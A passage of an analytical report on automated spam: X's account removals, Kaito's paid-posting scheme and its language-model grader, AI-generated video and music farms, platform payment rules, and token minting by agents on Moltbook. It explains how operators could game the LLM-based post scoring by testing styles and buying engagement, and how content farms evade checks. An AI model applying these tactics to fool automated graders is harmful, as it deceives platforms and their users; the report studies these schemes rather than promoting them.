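### Mistakes and missed accounts

X has not published an error rate for the April or July removals. Search Engine Journal mentions one user who was told that X had classed their account as spam, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. This was apparently a false positive, meaning a genuine human account that a platform wrongly classes as automated. One case doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But even if only one suspension in a hundred was a mistake, X would have wrongly removed 420 people in July, and about 3,000 on each day that it kept up the April rate.

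Reviews reveal some mistaken suspensions, but only when the account's owner asks for one. In X's figures, a wrongly suspended owner who gives up or opens a new account looks the same as a spammer who has left. X's rules also forbid opening a new account to get around a suspension, so someone suspended by mistake can end up breaking the rules by doing so.

It is equally hard to say how many automated accounts X missed. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes one user who welcomed the removal but thought there must be "millions more" because they still saw such replies. This is only an impression, and people may have written those replies themselves. Working out what share of the automated accounts X removed would require an estimate of their total number, based on checking a random sample of accounts.

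Another user complained about accounts that "only occasionally use that kind of automation". These accounts make any count somewhat arbitrary, because the same person may write most posts by hand but leave a reply tool running overnight. X has to choose how much automation justifies removal, and its total depends on that choice as much as on what the operators are doing.

### Whether nearly all spam is commercial

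Bier also made a much larger claim in July, that "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated". Much of the other evidence supports the general point: both lawsuits concern money, reply tools are marketed to people who want customers or followers, and X's payouts gave operators a non-political reason to farm engagement. But the 99.99 per cent figure would leave only one spam account in 10,000 with any other motive.

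The following month X said it had found 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", some of which had posted against building AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X gave no details about the operators, their links to China or how many people they had reached. X also did not explain what more than 199,000 of the accounts had been doing.

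If Bier was counting accounts and all 200,000 were political, X would need two billion spam accounts for the July figure to be right. If only 1,000 were political, it would need ten million, which is quite possible for a platform that can suspend 300,000 in a day. Bier may instead have been counting posts, or may not have regarded political campaigns as spam. The Chinese accounts may also have belonged to a business that sells posts to whoever pays, in which case the operators' motive was economic even if the customer's was not. Most spam on X may well be commercial, but Bier probably didn't mean "99.99%" literally.

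## Tokens for posting and the InfoFi ban

For just over a year, people could earn crypto tokens from outside companies for posting on X, whether or not X itself paid them. The largest of these InfoFi schemes was Yaps, run by the crypto data company Kaito. X banned all such schemes on 15 January 2026. The payments stopped so abruptly that the ban might have shown how much automated posting depended on them.

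### How Yaps worked

Kaito launched Yaps in December 2024. By February 2025 more than 400,000 people had registered, according to a profile of Kaito by the crypto exchange Binance (2025).

In one campaign, Kaia, a blockchain network, offered $100,000 worth of its own token to people who posted about it. To take part in such campaigns, users connected their X accounts to Kaito. Kaito's software then collected their posts through X's API, which lets outside programs read posts in bulk. *Katio Meets Aptos*, a thread on the Aptos blockchain's forum, told newcomers that they did not need to tag Kaito. Readers therefore could not necessarily tell that a post's author was competing for tokens.

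Kaito scored the posts and awarded points, called Yaps, every day. Lombard's *Kaito Yappers*, written by a project that ran a campaign, lists three criteria: the volume of relevant posts, the engagement they attracted, and their originality and depth. Kaito gave more weight to reactions from reputable accounts. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* reports that an author's standing also depended partly on influential followers, called "smart followers". The scores determined each user's place on a project's public leaderboard, and users near the top could receive the project's tokens. Yaps also entitled users to a share of Kaito's own token, KAITO.

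Language models did part of the scoring. According to a summary of Kaito's official FAQ by the crypto news site ChainCatcher, large language models read posts in several languages, filtered out spam and rewarded insight. Lumiterra, another project with a campaign, told participants that a post might have earned nothing because Kaito's "LLM-based evaluation system" had not rated it insightful or original enough, and warned them that "spamming buzzwords" would not work.

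### Automatic grading of machine-written posts

This grading probably stopped spam programs that repeat fixed text, but another language model could write a relevant post that sounded like analysis. A grader that sees only the text cannot tell whether the author has tried a product or just asked a model to praise it. Paying for posts encourages "posts that look like good posts to an algorithm", as the newsletter theweb3marketer put it after the ban.

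An operator with 20 accounts could also learn from the scores by giving each account a different style, seeing which earned the most points, and instructing the model to write more posts in that style. This would work even if the operator knew nothing about Kaito's formula.

Weighting engagement by reputation was a stronger defence, since well-written text does not by itself attract influential followers. But operators could buy reactions. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, described spammers who posted AI-generated "gm" and "gn" (good morning and good night) messages, tagged current reward programmes, and paid networks for engagement. Greetings contain no insight, so if this tactic worked, it was probably because of the engagement score.

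Human participants had little reason to write carefully either. In Yape's *AI Weapon of Mass Attention*, a group of campaign organisers described one of their earlier campaigns, which produced about 40,000 posts. Most were "low-effort, recycled material", and the campaign brought in few real users, but it still appeared on Kaito's leaderboards. Yape, which was promoting its own alternative, did not say how many of the posts were automated. It argued that rewards were spread too thinly for careful work to make sense. A pool the size of Kaia's, divided equally among 40,000 posts, would pay $2.50 per post, which is poor pay for an hour's research but very good pay for a paragraph generated by a language model.

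### Kaito's defences

By July 2025, Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, had admitted that the leaderboards had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming". Hu blamed AI tools and X's payouts, according to blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* (2025). Kaito announced that it would require a minimum reputation to join a leaderboard and would penalize manipulation.

In August Kaito stopped counting replies, to discourage what it called "reply-guy circles", groups of accounts that answered one another to raise their scores. It also added filters for new accounts, bought followers and paid engagement, according to blocmates' *"KaitoFail?" New Rules Ignite War Between Big and Small Creator Accounts* (2025). One client, GOAT Network, built its own leaderboard, which added a measure of originality to Kaito's ranking.

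These defences did not solve the problem. On the day of the ban, Hu wrote that after a year of experiments, low quality and spam "largely remained across the broader crypto space", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). Hu partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes, some with no entry requirements. The point about rivals is reasonable, because an operator whom Kaito excluded could post similar text for a laxer scheme, and X's users would still see the spam.

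The share of posts that were automated is much harder to establish. Shahid's *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* (2026) reported that bot networks and low-quality farms "increasingly dominated leaderboards", but gave no figures. The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, also blames AI-generated spam, but its summary is labelled "AI generated" and contains no count.

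### The 7.75 million posts

*X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* (Spirkovski) reports that bots generated 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January 2026, a rise of 1,224 per cent that the data company CryptoQuant attributed to InfoFi.

The number comes from a post on X by CryptoQuant's founder, Ki Young Ju, on 10 January. ForkLog's *YouTube Crypto Content Views Plummet to Lowest Since 2021* (2026) reproduces the post: "Bots generated 7,754,367 posts yesterday, up 1,224%." Ju did not explain there how the bots were identified. Oramas (2026), in *Crypto Bots Run Wild as X Cracks Down on the Wrong Users*, instead described the same figure as the number of posts tied to the keyword "crypto".

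Ju probably got the count of 7.75 million posts from X's own Radar tool, though this is unconfirmed. MEXC's *CryptoQuant CEO Slams X Platform Over Bot Spam Crisis* (2026) credited the count to "CryptoQuant's Radar tool". X's Radar tracks how often people mention a keyword, according to Social Media Today. Ordinal, which sells software for scheduling posts, says the tool gives the number of posts matching a search and a graph of the past three days. If Ju used it, the 7.75 million included every matching post, whether or not a bot wrote it, and "bots" was Ju's interpretation.

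The percentage implies an earlier level of about 586,000 posts, though Ju's post gives no date for it. Automated accounts could well explain a thirteenfold jump, but its timing is hard to attribute to InfoFi because Kaito had been rewarding posts for more than a year and had recently made its rules stricter. In the remarks Oramas quotes, Ju said only that Kaito "shares some blame" and called X's failure to distinguish bots from humans "the real problem".

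### The ban

X gave Kaito very little notice. By Hu's account, summarised in Tiger Research's *What If*, Kaito received an email about a possible review on 13 January and a formal legal notice the next day. It learned of the decision on 15 January from a public post by Nikita Bier.

Bier said that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting, because InfoFi had led to "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". X revoked the apps' API access, so they could no longer collect posts and count reactions automatically. It also banned InfoFi communities, including a 157,000-member community for Kaito users. Bier offered to help developers move their businesses to X's competitors Threads and Bluesky.

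KAITO was down 14.5 per cent when The Block published its report that morning. KAITO's 24-hour fall reached 20.4 per cent, according to BitPinas' *X Bans InfoFi Apps That Paid Users to Post, Citing Spam Surge*, while rival Cookie DAO's token fell 17.9 per cent.

Kaito announced that it would close Yaps and its reward leaderboards. Cookie shut down Snaps, its equivalent of Yaps, but said it remained a paying customer of X's API. X was evidently still willing to sell data to a company that analysed posts, as long as it did not pay people to write them. Some projects had paid Cookie for campaigns in advance, and Cookie had to work out how to settle its obligations to participants.

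Kaito's replacement, Kaito Studio, lets brands choose creators who meet set criteria and covers YouTube and TikTok as well as X. Hu wrote that a "permissionless" model, in which anyone could take part, was "no longer viable". Selection should make farming harder, because an operator has to get a brand to choose each account instead of just registering it.

Kaito's scores are also used on Polymarket, a betting site that runs markets on "mindshare", Kaito's measure of how much attention a subject receives. One of these markets drew more than $1.3 million in bets, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Kaito After YAPS* (2026). The markets don't pay people to post, but a trader who bet that a company's mindshare would rise could profit from running accounts that post about it. A large bet could give one person a strong reason to flood X with posts, whereas Yaps paid many people small amounts.

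### What happened to the spam

Bier expected X to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". That depended on the bots' operators realising it, and those with no other income from their accounts had good reason to stop at once.

Kaito and X could test whether accounts registered for Yaps posted less because of the ban. Kaito knows which accounts registered, and X has their posts, so they could compare how often those accounts and similar unregistered ones posted before and after the ban. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison, or even a count of crypto replies in the following months.

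General figures on crypto discussion are a poor measure of the ban's effect. In early 2026 the data firm Santiment told The Defiant, a crypto news outlet, that mentions of cryptocurrency on social media were declining. Paid posters leaving could explain this, but Santiment took it as a sign that small investors had been losing interest since Bitcoin's peak in October. Views of crypto videos on YouTube had also fallen to their lowest level since January 2021 before X announced the ban, according to figures reported by ForkLog.

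X was changing its ranking system at about the same time. In the week before the ban, it began to penalise very short posts such as "gm", then reversed the change after crypto users objected, Social Media Today reported. KAITO had also lost about three-quarters of its peak value before the ban, so some people may already have stopped posting for it. Others may have expected the ban, as holders withdrew more than a million KAITO from staking, which locks tokens up, about a week beforehand. This was 20 to 30 times the usual volume, according to Incrypted's *Information Blockade* (2026).

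Automated replies continued on X, which was still suspending large numbers of accounts in April and July. But most of the accounts X described in July were posting about AI, so they are weak evidence that InfoFi operators had carried on. The day after the ban, *The Year of Slop* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) pointed out that X itself still rewarded engagement, and that the easiest way to gain followers was still to post and reply more, which a program could do. InfoFi operators could easily have redirected their existing accounts to this purpose, but it is unknown how many did.

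It is also unclear how much of the spam moved to other platforms. Incrypted called a quick move to Threads or Bluesky unlikely, because their audiences and mechanics differ from X's, and neither Kaito nor Cookie announced plans to rebuild its old scheme there.

### The case for paying small creators

The ban also hurt people who wrote their own posts. Incrypted noted that some of them had followed the rules, produced good work and lost an income without a transition period. By some estimates, the most active participants could earn tens of thousands of dollars a month, though there are no reliable data on earnings.

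Tiger Research had earlier made a broader case for InfoFi, arguing that platforms kept the money generated by users' attention, while well-known accounts took most of the attention and rewards. It said InfoFi could let less prominent people earn something for useful work by measuring their contributions and paying for them. Yaps was easier to enter than X's own scheme, which required minimum numbers of followers and impressions.

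In practice, Kaito's scoring favoured people who were already influential. Blockworks reported that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, led in early 2025 and then lost first place to Changpeng Zhao of Binance. Kaito's later defences made things harder for beginners. One user called the August changes "a disaster for small accounts", and others objected that such accounts relied on replies to be seen. Another complained that Kaito still did not detect posts in Arabic. Hu acknowledged that the new rules might exclude good newcomers. This is hard to avoid because a genuine beginner and a new bot can both have a recent account, few followers and no reputation.

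Yape's campaign brought in few customers, but Yape also said that people in crypto treated mindshare as a leading sign of a project's prospects. A project could therefore benefit from appearing popular even if hardly anyone who read the posts tried its product. A bot's posts could serve that purpose as well as a person's, provided that Kaito counted them.

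## Automated video and music accounts

A video account costs more to run than a reply account, because operators pay for generated video by the second. It can also reach far more people. TikTok recommends videos from accounts with few followers, so millions of people may see a clip from an account less than a week old.

### The production pipeline

An operator starts with a subject, usually one that is already popular. Next, a video model turns a script or scene description into a clip, or a music model turns it into a song. A program can publish the result at a set time. The operator then checks which posts drew views and makes more like them.

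A language model can suggest subjects, draft the script, expand it into the detailed prompt that a video model needs, and add captions in several languages. Other kinds of model produce the pictures, voices and music, and an ordinary scheduling program can upload the results. A person, a program or a language model agent could decide what to make next.

Some operators don't need a language model even for the writing. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) describe Yapper.so, a website that offers ready-made prompts and access to video models. Its customers can start from a format that has already gone viral, such as a fake clip of a politician. This saves time and money, since each failed prompt uses up paid credits. The site displays reviews from customers who say their income has grown, but these are no more reliable than other sellers' testimonials.

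### 354 accounts on TikTok

Stanusch and colleagues did their study for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. They opened a TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI-generated videos so that TikTok would recommend more. They held three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, watching recommended videos to the end if they looked AI-generated and skipping the others within five seconds. They identified 383 accounts in all and checked 354 of them daily from 13 August to 13 September.

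These accounts had published 43,798 posts, almost all AI-generated, with more than 4.5 billion views in total. According to the study's summary, all the posts appeared during the month of monitoring, but according to its results section, only 9,898 did. The smaller number is far more plausible, because the larger one would mean about seven posts a day from each of the 205 active accounts, and the study reports an average of about one.

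TikTok tends to recommend videos that hold people's attention, so this method finds successful accounts more easily than failures. It also cannot show how common such accounts are. Kapwing, a company that sells video software, tried to get closer to that figure by measuring how many videos were AI-generated junk. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing put 59 per cent of 10,742 videos shown to new TikTok accounts in that category, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. TikTok has little information about a new user's tastes, so established users may see a different mix.

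Even in AI Forensics' sample, success was very uneven. The ten most-viewed accounts collected about 346 million views during the month, and none of them was among the ten that posted most. One account published 167 videos that averaged only 915 views. Across the active accounts, the correlation between posts and views was 0.20, because a few viral videos outweighed the rest. Operators cannot tell in advance which clips will succeed, so they have reason to make many and copy the ones that do. Among the most-viewed accounts, successful clips often featured animals or toddlers.

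### How much was automated

AI Forensics calls these "agentic AI accounts" and defines them as accounts that use generative AI to automate production and rapidly test what attracts an audience. Its researchers judged by eye whether each account's posts were AI-generated. They could not see what software the accounts used, so the sample could have included people who typed prompts into OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and uploaded each clip by hand.

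The best evidence of automation is the volume and sameness of the posts. One account published 70 videos in a day, and many accounts repeated a scene with slight changes, as if they had reused a prompt. A person with the clips ready could also upload 70 videos in an eight-hour day, at a rate of one every seven minutes. Most of the accounts posted far less. Only 61 published more than once a day on average, and 123 published nothing all month. This inactivity is some evidence against automation, although an operator may switch off a program that isn't earning money.

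Exact upload times would point to a scheduling program if posts were regularly spaced or appeared on several accounts at the same second, but they wouldn't show whether a person or a model had chosen the subject. The NATO researchers' system showed that full automation is possible. But AI Forensics' study doesn't estimate how many of the 354 accounts were fully automated, and it provides no evidence that any was a language model agent.

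### What TikTok would pay

Stanusch and colleagues judged only 13 per cent of the posts eligible to earn money directly from TikTok. At the start of the monitoring, 129 accounts had the 10,000 followers that the Creator Rewards Program requires. Of these, 89 also reached 100,000 views in 30 days, and 62 of those had made at least one video longer than a minute.

The main obstacle was length. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds because a video model produced about that much at once. To be paid, an operator had to join at least six clips. One video told a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children who fell into a hole, then told it again with slightly different pictures. The operator had probably used two versions that the model generated from the same prompt.

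At the prices Stanusch and colleagues collected in 2025, a minute of video cost $4.80 from one of Alibaba's models and $24 from Google's Veo 3. If TikTok pays 40 cents to $1 per thousand qualified views, as Soundstripe estimates, the cheaper video would need 4,800 to 12,000 qualified views to cover its cost, and the more expensive one 24,000 to 60,000. A popular video can easily get that many, but its earnings also have to cover the cost of the unpopular ones. If only one video in 20 succeeded and the rest earned nothing, the successful one would need between 96,000 and 1.2 million views. TikTok's one-minute rule is therefore a real barrier to farming with generated video, though the barrier will shrink as models get cheaper and produce longer clips.

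Some operators looked for other sources of income. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 accounts that advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles, and 12 that posted advertisements. Two of the 12 promoted health supplements, and their views fell steeply once they started. Audiences that come for strange videos may not be worth much to advertisers.

### Invented protests

*TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, describes 550 TikTok accounts that published AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. The researchers also spoke to some of the operators. The videos showed, for example, huge pro-government marches in Spain and London police arresting pro-Palestinian demonstrators. Maldita.es found more than 5,800 of these videos, connected to 18 countries and with over 89 million views.

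Unlike political campaigns, some of the accounts published false videos in support of every candidate in the same election, and some had posted about babies or psychics before moving on to protests. In an interview for Hendrix's *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (2026), two members of Maldita.es said that some profiles offered American TikTok accounts for sale, while others asked for help reaching 10,000 followers, the threshold for Creator Rewards. Sellers the researchers contacted confirmed that they were trading accounts and said some were already earning money from TikTok.

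One man who ran about six accounts explained his whole method to the researchers, apparently hoping they would work with him. He used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to get access to Sora through Canada. He then opened accounts in countries where TikTok pays creators, and posted about the news because it attracted followers fastest. A model made the videos, but he chose each subject based on what had succeeded before. He is only one operator and may not be typical.

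Some accounts using this method went from a handful of followers to more than 10,000 in a week, and sellers claimed to have gained 50,000 in three or four days with the right story.

The evidence that TikTok paid these accounts is weaker. TikTok doesn't disclose which accounts it pays, and Maldita.es gives no count of them. It relies on the eligibility rules and on what operators said, but operators who sell accounts have a reason to exaggerate, since they can charge more for an account that supposedly earns money already. The investigation shows convincingly that operators were pursuing TikTok's payments, but not how often they received them.

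The payments would have been small even if every one of the 89 million views had qualified. At Soundstripe's rates, they would have totaled roughly $36,000 to $89,000, or $65 to $160 per account. The true figure for these videos must be lower, since accounts earned nothing from TikTok before they qualified. However, an operator could use protest videos to attract followers and then earn more from other videos or by selling the account.

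### Selling the audience

Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, studied what happens to YouTube channels after a sale. From October 2024 to March 2025 they monitored Fameswap, an online market for social media accounts, and found 4,641 YouTube channels on offer. Recorded sales on the market exceeded $1 million in that period. Researchers can track a YouTube channel after a sale because it keeps the same identification number when its owner changes its name and videos.

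One channel with 1.19 million subscribers published entertaining facts, mostly in videos made with AI tools, and later became a political news channel with no trace of its former identity. Among the channels that changed owners, 53 per cent later published material on subjects that YouTube regulates closely, such as finance and politics. Most repurposed channels were not suspended, and they generally gained subscribers.

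The researchers also compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million YouTube channels, taken roughly three months apart. They estimated that 0.25 per cent, or around 3,500 channels, had taken on a new identity. Some of these may not have been sold, and the estimate includes channels built by hand as well as automated ones.

An operator who plans to sell an account needs it to survive only until the buyer has paid. If the platform removes it the following month, the buyer bears the loss. An operator who can gather 10,000 followers in a week is at risk of losing the account only briefly, so a platform would have to act within days to make the business unprofitable.

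### Music without listeners

Video operators still generally need people to watch, but operators on music services can automate the audience too. The French streaming service Deezer (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent.

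If 85 per cent of streams of AI-generated music are fake, real listening to it makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer. This estimate is rough because it combines a 2026 figure for the music's share of streams with a 2025 fraud rate. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people hear them and operators have more reason to use bots.

Fake listeners are profitable because streaming services commonly pay musicians from a shared pool in proportion to their plays. The bots don't need AI to play a song, but generated tracks make the fraud less conspicuous. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so an operator could instead play each of 10,000 songs a hundred times. Music models can generate those songs, which somebody previously had to write or steal.

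There is no comparable estimate of fake views for AI-generated videos. Some of the 4.5 billion views in AI Forensics' study may have been bought, since views are cheap. During the month, 19 accounts lost more than 100 followers each, possibly because TikTok had removed fake ones. But Deezer's 85 per cent would be a poor guide to TikTok, because TikTok recommends these videos to people. Many viewers evidently watched them. Among the posts with comments, 16.5 per cent had at least one that mentioned AI or questioned whether the video was real.

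### Rules on mass-produced content

A music service can refuse to pay for fake listeners without judging the music, but platforms that want to stop paying for mass-produced videos that real people watch have to judge the videos themselves. YouTube, TikTok and Meta do this differently.

YouTube has the most detailed payment rules. It does not pay channels for content that seems templated or interchangeable from one video to the next. Its examples include AI-generated videos made with generic templates and without the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective". It also excludes videos that rely on shock or emotional manipulation, such as repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress, and channels on which an AI "doctor" or similar persona gives advice on sensitive topics. Creators can still use AI to edit scripts or to illustrate a story they invented.

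YouTube introduced these categories on 16 July 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) reported that YouTube had changed only its explanation of the rules. This is true of templates, which the policy already covered in June. But the June version of YouTube's page did not mention AI personas and had no general ban on emotionally manipulative formulas. Even if YouTube's reviewers already rejected such channels, creators could not have learned this from the page.

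YouTube's payment rules concern what the videos are like, and only partly how they are made. A person who makes near-identical slideshows by hand can lose payment, while a fully automated channel with varied stories might keep it. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) that AI could produce both great videos and "content farming". Reviewers may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those that account for most of its watch time. They cannot check everything, because the site receives more than 20 million videos a day. An operator could pass such a review with a few careful videos if the rest attracted little attention, but the rest would then earn little.

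TikTok relies more on labels and on removing accounts. Its guidelines, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026), require creators to label realistic AI-generated scenes and prohibit AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance. The videos of invented protests clearly broke the second rule. Some of them were labeled, but labeled videos can still break that rule.

The labelling rule was also poorly enforced when AI Forensics checked roughly 25,000 posts. Creators had disclosed the use of AI on about 42 per cent of them, and TikTok had added its own label to only 347, or 1.38 per cent. TikTok had less reason to label posts that creators had already disclosed, but it labelled only about 2.4 per cent of the rest. By July 2026 TikTok said it had labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion in late 2025. That total includes labels that creators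 added themselves, and the increase could reflect either better detection or more AI videos.

In the same month, TikTok announced a test that would try to detect whole accounts "dedicated to posting AI-generated spam" about politics, finance or medicine (ChannelX, 2026). This approach suits the protest accounts, since an operator's intentions are easier to see in a hundred videos than in one. The test would apparently not affect the operators of cat and toddler videos. The announcement did not explain how TikTok would define a spam account or what would happen to one, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*.

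TikTok is stricter where it pays commission on sales. In May 2026, its US shopping service banned AI-generated voices and still images from livestreams and from videos that sell products, according to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's quality rules ban AI voices and still images from lives* (2026). Sellers who break the rule can lose access to commission. Banning a technique is simpler than applying YouTube's test of originality, but it also affects honest sellers who would rather not use their own voice.

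Meta's rules are mainly about copying. Its *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) defines original content as something a page's owner "filmed or produced directly". Facebook shows copied videos to fewer people, and accounts that mostly post them can lose their payments. Adding a border to somebody else's video or changing its speed does not make it original. Tubefilter noted that Facebook does not class content as spam or low quality just because it is AI-generated. A newly generated video might therefore count as original even if its operator had made a hundred others from the same prompt. The rule could even encourage operators to use AI, because they can replace stolen videos with generated ones at little cost.

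X now excludes automated posts from payment altogether, but none of the three does. All three also have a commercial interest in generated video. Google sells the video model Veo, TikTok's owner ByteDance makes one called Seedance, and Meta has launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. They would find it awkward to promote these products while refusing to pay for what people make with them.

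The differences matter to an operator choosing where to post. A channel that repeats the story of the cat and the children would probably fail YouTube's test, since the characters' situation and its outcome stay the same. On TikTok, the same videos could qualify if they were long enough and the account did not fall under the spam rules. They would probably meet Facebook's originality rule unless someone else had posted them first.

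## Token minting by agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Accounts publish posts in topic communities and comment and vote on them. Most posts in its first two months were attempts to collect crypto tokens, so Moltbook seems a good place to study whether agents pursue rewards on their own initiative or only when their operators tell them to.

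### Agents on a timer

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on its user's behalf. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, using a mechanism called the heartbeat. Moltbook instructs agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit the agent reads recent posts, then posts, comments or does nothing, depending on the model's output. It then stays inactive until the next heartbeat, although its operator can prompt it to post at any time.

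Anyone who holds a Moltbook account's access key can post from it using a program that contains no language model. Some researchers have nevertheless treated the site's population as entirely artificial. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users "in the interaction loop", and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes posting as restricted to verified AI agents.

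Ayan (2026) points out in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that Moltbook does not verify whether an account belongs to an agent. Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could also use the exposed system to post as any agent.

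### Minting with a post

The outside developers who brought token rewards to Moltbook did so through a convention called MBC-20, under which an account claims, or "mints", tokens by publishing a short line of code. Ayan gives this example:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

The four fields name the protocol, the operation, the token and the amount, so this post claims 100 units of a token called CLAW. An indexer, a program that runs outside Moltbook, reads such posts and credits the tokens to the accounts that published them. An operator can use another command to link an account to a crypto wallet and then claim the tokens on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Of the two remaining commands, one creates a new token with a capped supply and the other transfers tokens between wallets.

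The developers adapted MBC-20 from BRC-20, a Bitcoin convention in which the blockchain stores the messages and an indexer tracks the balances. According to *BRC-20* (2023), the indexer credits a claim only if it is within the limit for a single claim and the token's total supply has not run out. Bitcoin users also pay a transaction fee for every claim, while a post on Moltbook costs almost nothing.

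A cap on a token's supply gives operators a reason to claim early, often and from many accounts. If the cap is 10 million units and each post claims 100, the supply runs out after 100,000 posts and anyone who posts later gets nothing.

Ayan does not report what the tokens sold for, so it is unclear how much money operators made. Li mentions a Moltbook-related cryptocurrency that rose by 1,800 per cent, which shows that speculators were interested in the site, but not that anyone would pay much for 100 CLAW.

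### Minters and talkers

Ayan collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments made between 27 January and 29 March, then separated token transactions from ordinary writing. Transactions made up 62.8 per cent of the posts. Nearly all were minting claims, but Ayan also counted commands that launch new tokens and posts that register wallets.

Transactions were much shorter than conversational posts, typically 78 characters compared with 630. Only 8.2 per cent of transactions received a comment, compared with 61.3 per cent of conversational posts.

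Transactions and conversation also came largely from separate accounts. Of about 173,000 accounts that posted, 63.7 per cent published only transactions, 32.7 per cent published only conversation, and under 4 per cent published both. These figures cover only posts, so some of the minting accounts may have joined conversations by commenting.

Minting peaked on 9 February, when minting and other transactions made up 356,484 of 371,221 posts, or 96 per cent. On the same day 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, more than two-fifths of all the accounts that posted during the two months. These new accounts averaged at most about five posts each that day. So many new accounts would make sense if operators were spreading their claims over as many accounts as they could register.

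Similar minting rushes had happened on blockchains with no forum for AI agents involved. According to *There Will Be Spam* (2026), BRC-20-style messages once made up nearly 90 per cent of transactions on some networks built on Ethereum, and over 99 per cent of those messages were speculative minting. People evidently mint tokens in enormous numbers when minting is cheap, and use whatever software makes it faster.

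### After the peak

The rush was short. By late February Moltbook was receiving only tens of thousands of posts a day, and by March about as many of the daily posts were conversation as minting. Transactions made up most posts over the whole period only because there were so many in February.

One likely reason for the decline is that Moltbook deleted minting posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares posts collected on 9 February with those collected a week later. It reports that 57,093 had disappeared, and that 86.8 per cent of these contained words associated with minting spam. The site had removed 89 per cent of the posts recorded for 9 February.

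The real number of deletions may have been much higher. Ayan's data contain about 1.1 million posts from the first 16 days, but Chen and colleagues could retrieve only 236,104 on 16 February. Limits on what Moltbook's servers return could explain part of the difference.

Deleting a post doesn't necessarily take away the tokens it earned, because the indexer keeps the balances. If the indexer had already read the post, the operator could keep the tokens unless the indexer cancelled them. Deletion would discourage minting only if Moltbook removed posts before the indexer read them, or suspended accounts before their operators claimed the tokens. The rush to mint may also have ended because popular tokens reached their caps or lost their value.

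Removing the spam did not revive conversation. Chen and colleagues found that surviving posts from before 7 February averaged 31.7 comments, those from the next three days 8.3, and those from the week after 1.7. Genuine interest probably fell less steeply than these averages, because the later posts had had less time to attract comments and automated commenters had inflated the earlier figure.

Ayan examined 2,436 accounts that had both minted tokens and held conversations, and that were active for at least a week. In the second half of their activity, 59.1 per cent moved towards conversation and 19 per cent towards minting. Ayan suggests that operators may have set their agents to mint because it was easy and later given them something else to do, perhaps because minting had become less rewarding. Some agents may also have drifted from one activity to the other under the same instructions,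 but one cannot tell from the posts alone.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Li tried to work out how many agents were directed by people from the timing of the agents' posts. An agent running only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, which should become uneven if an operator prompts it whenever they like. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

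Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4.25 hours and the standard deviation is 0.43 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.10. Another agent has gaps of 0.1, 15, 0.4 and 1.5 hours. Its average gap is also 4.25 hours, but the standard deviation is 6.23 hours, so the coefficient is 1.47. Although the two agents post equally often, only the second agent's irregular timing suggests that a person intervened.

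Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. The first version of Li's paper, dated 7 February 2026, covered ten days and included accounts with at least three posts. A revision five days later covered fourteen days and raised the minimum to five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Interpretation | First version | Revision |
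|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

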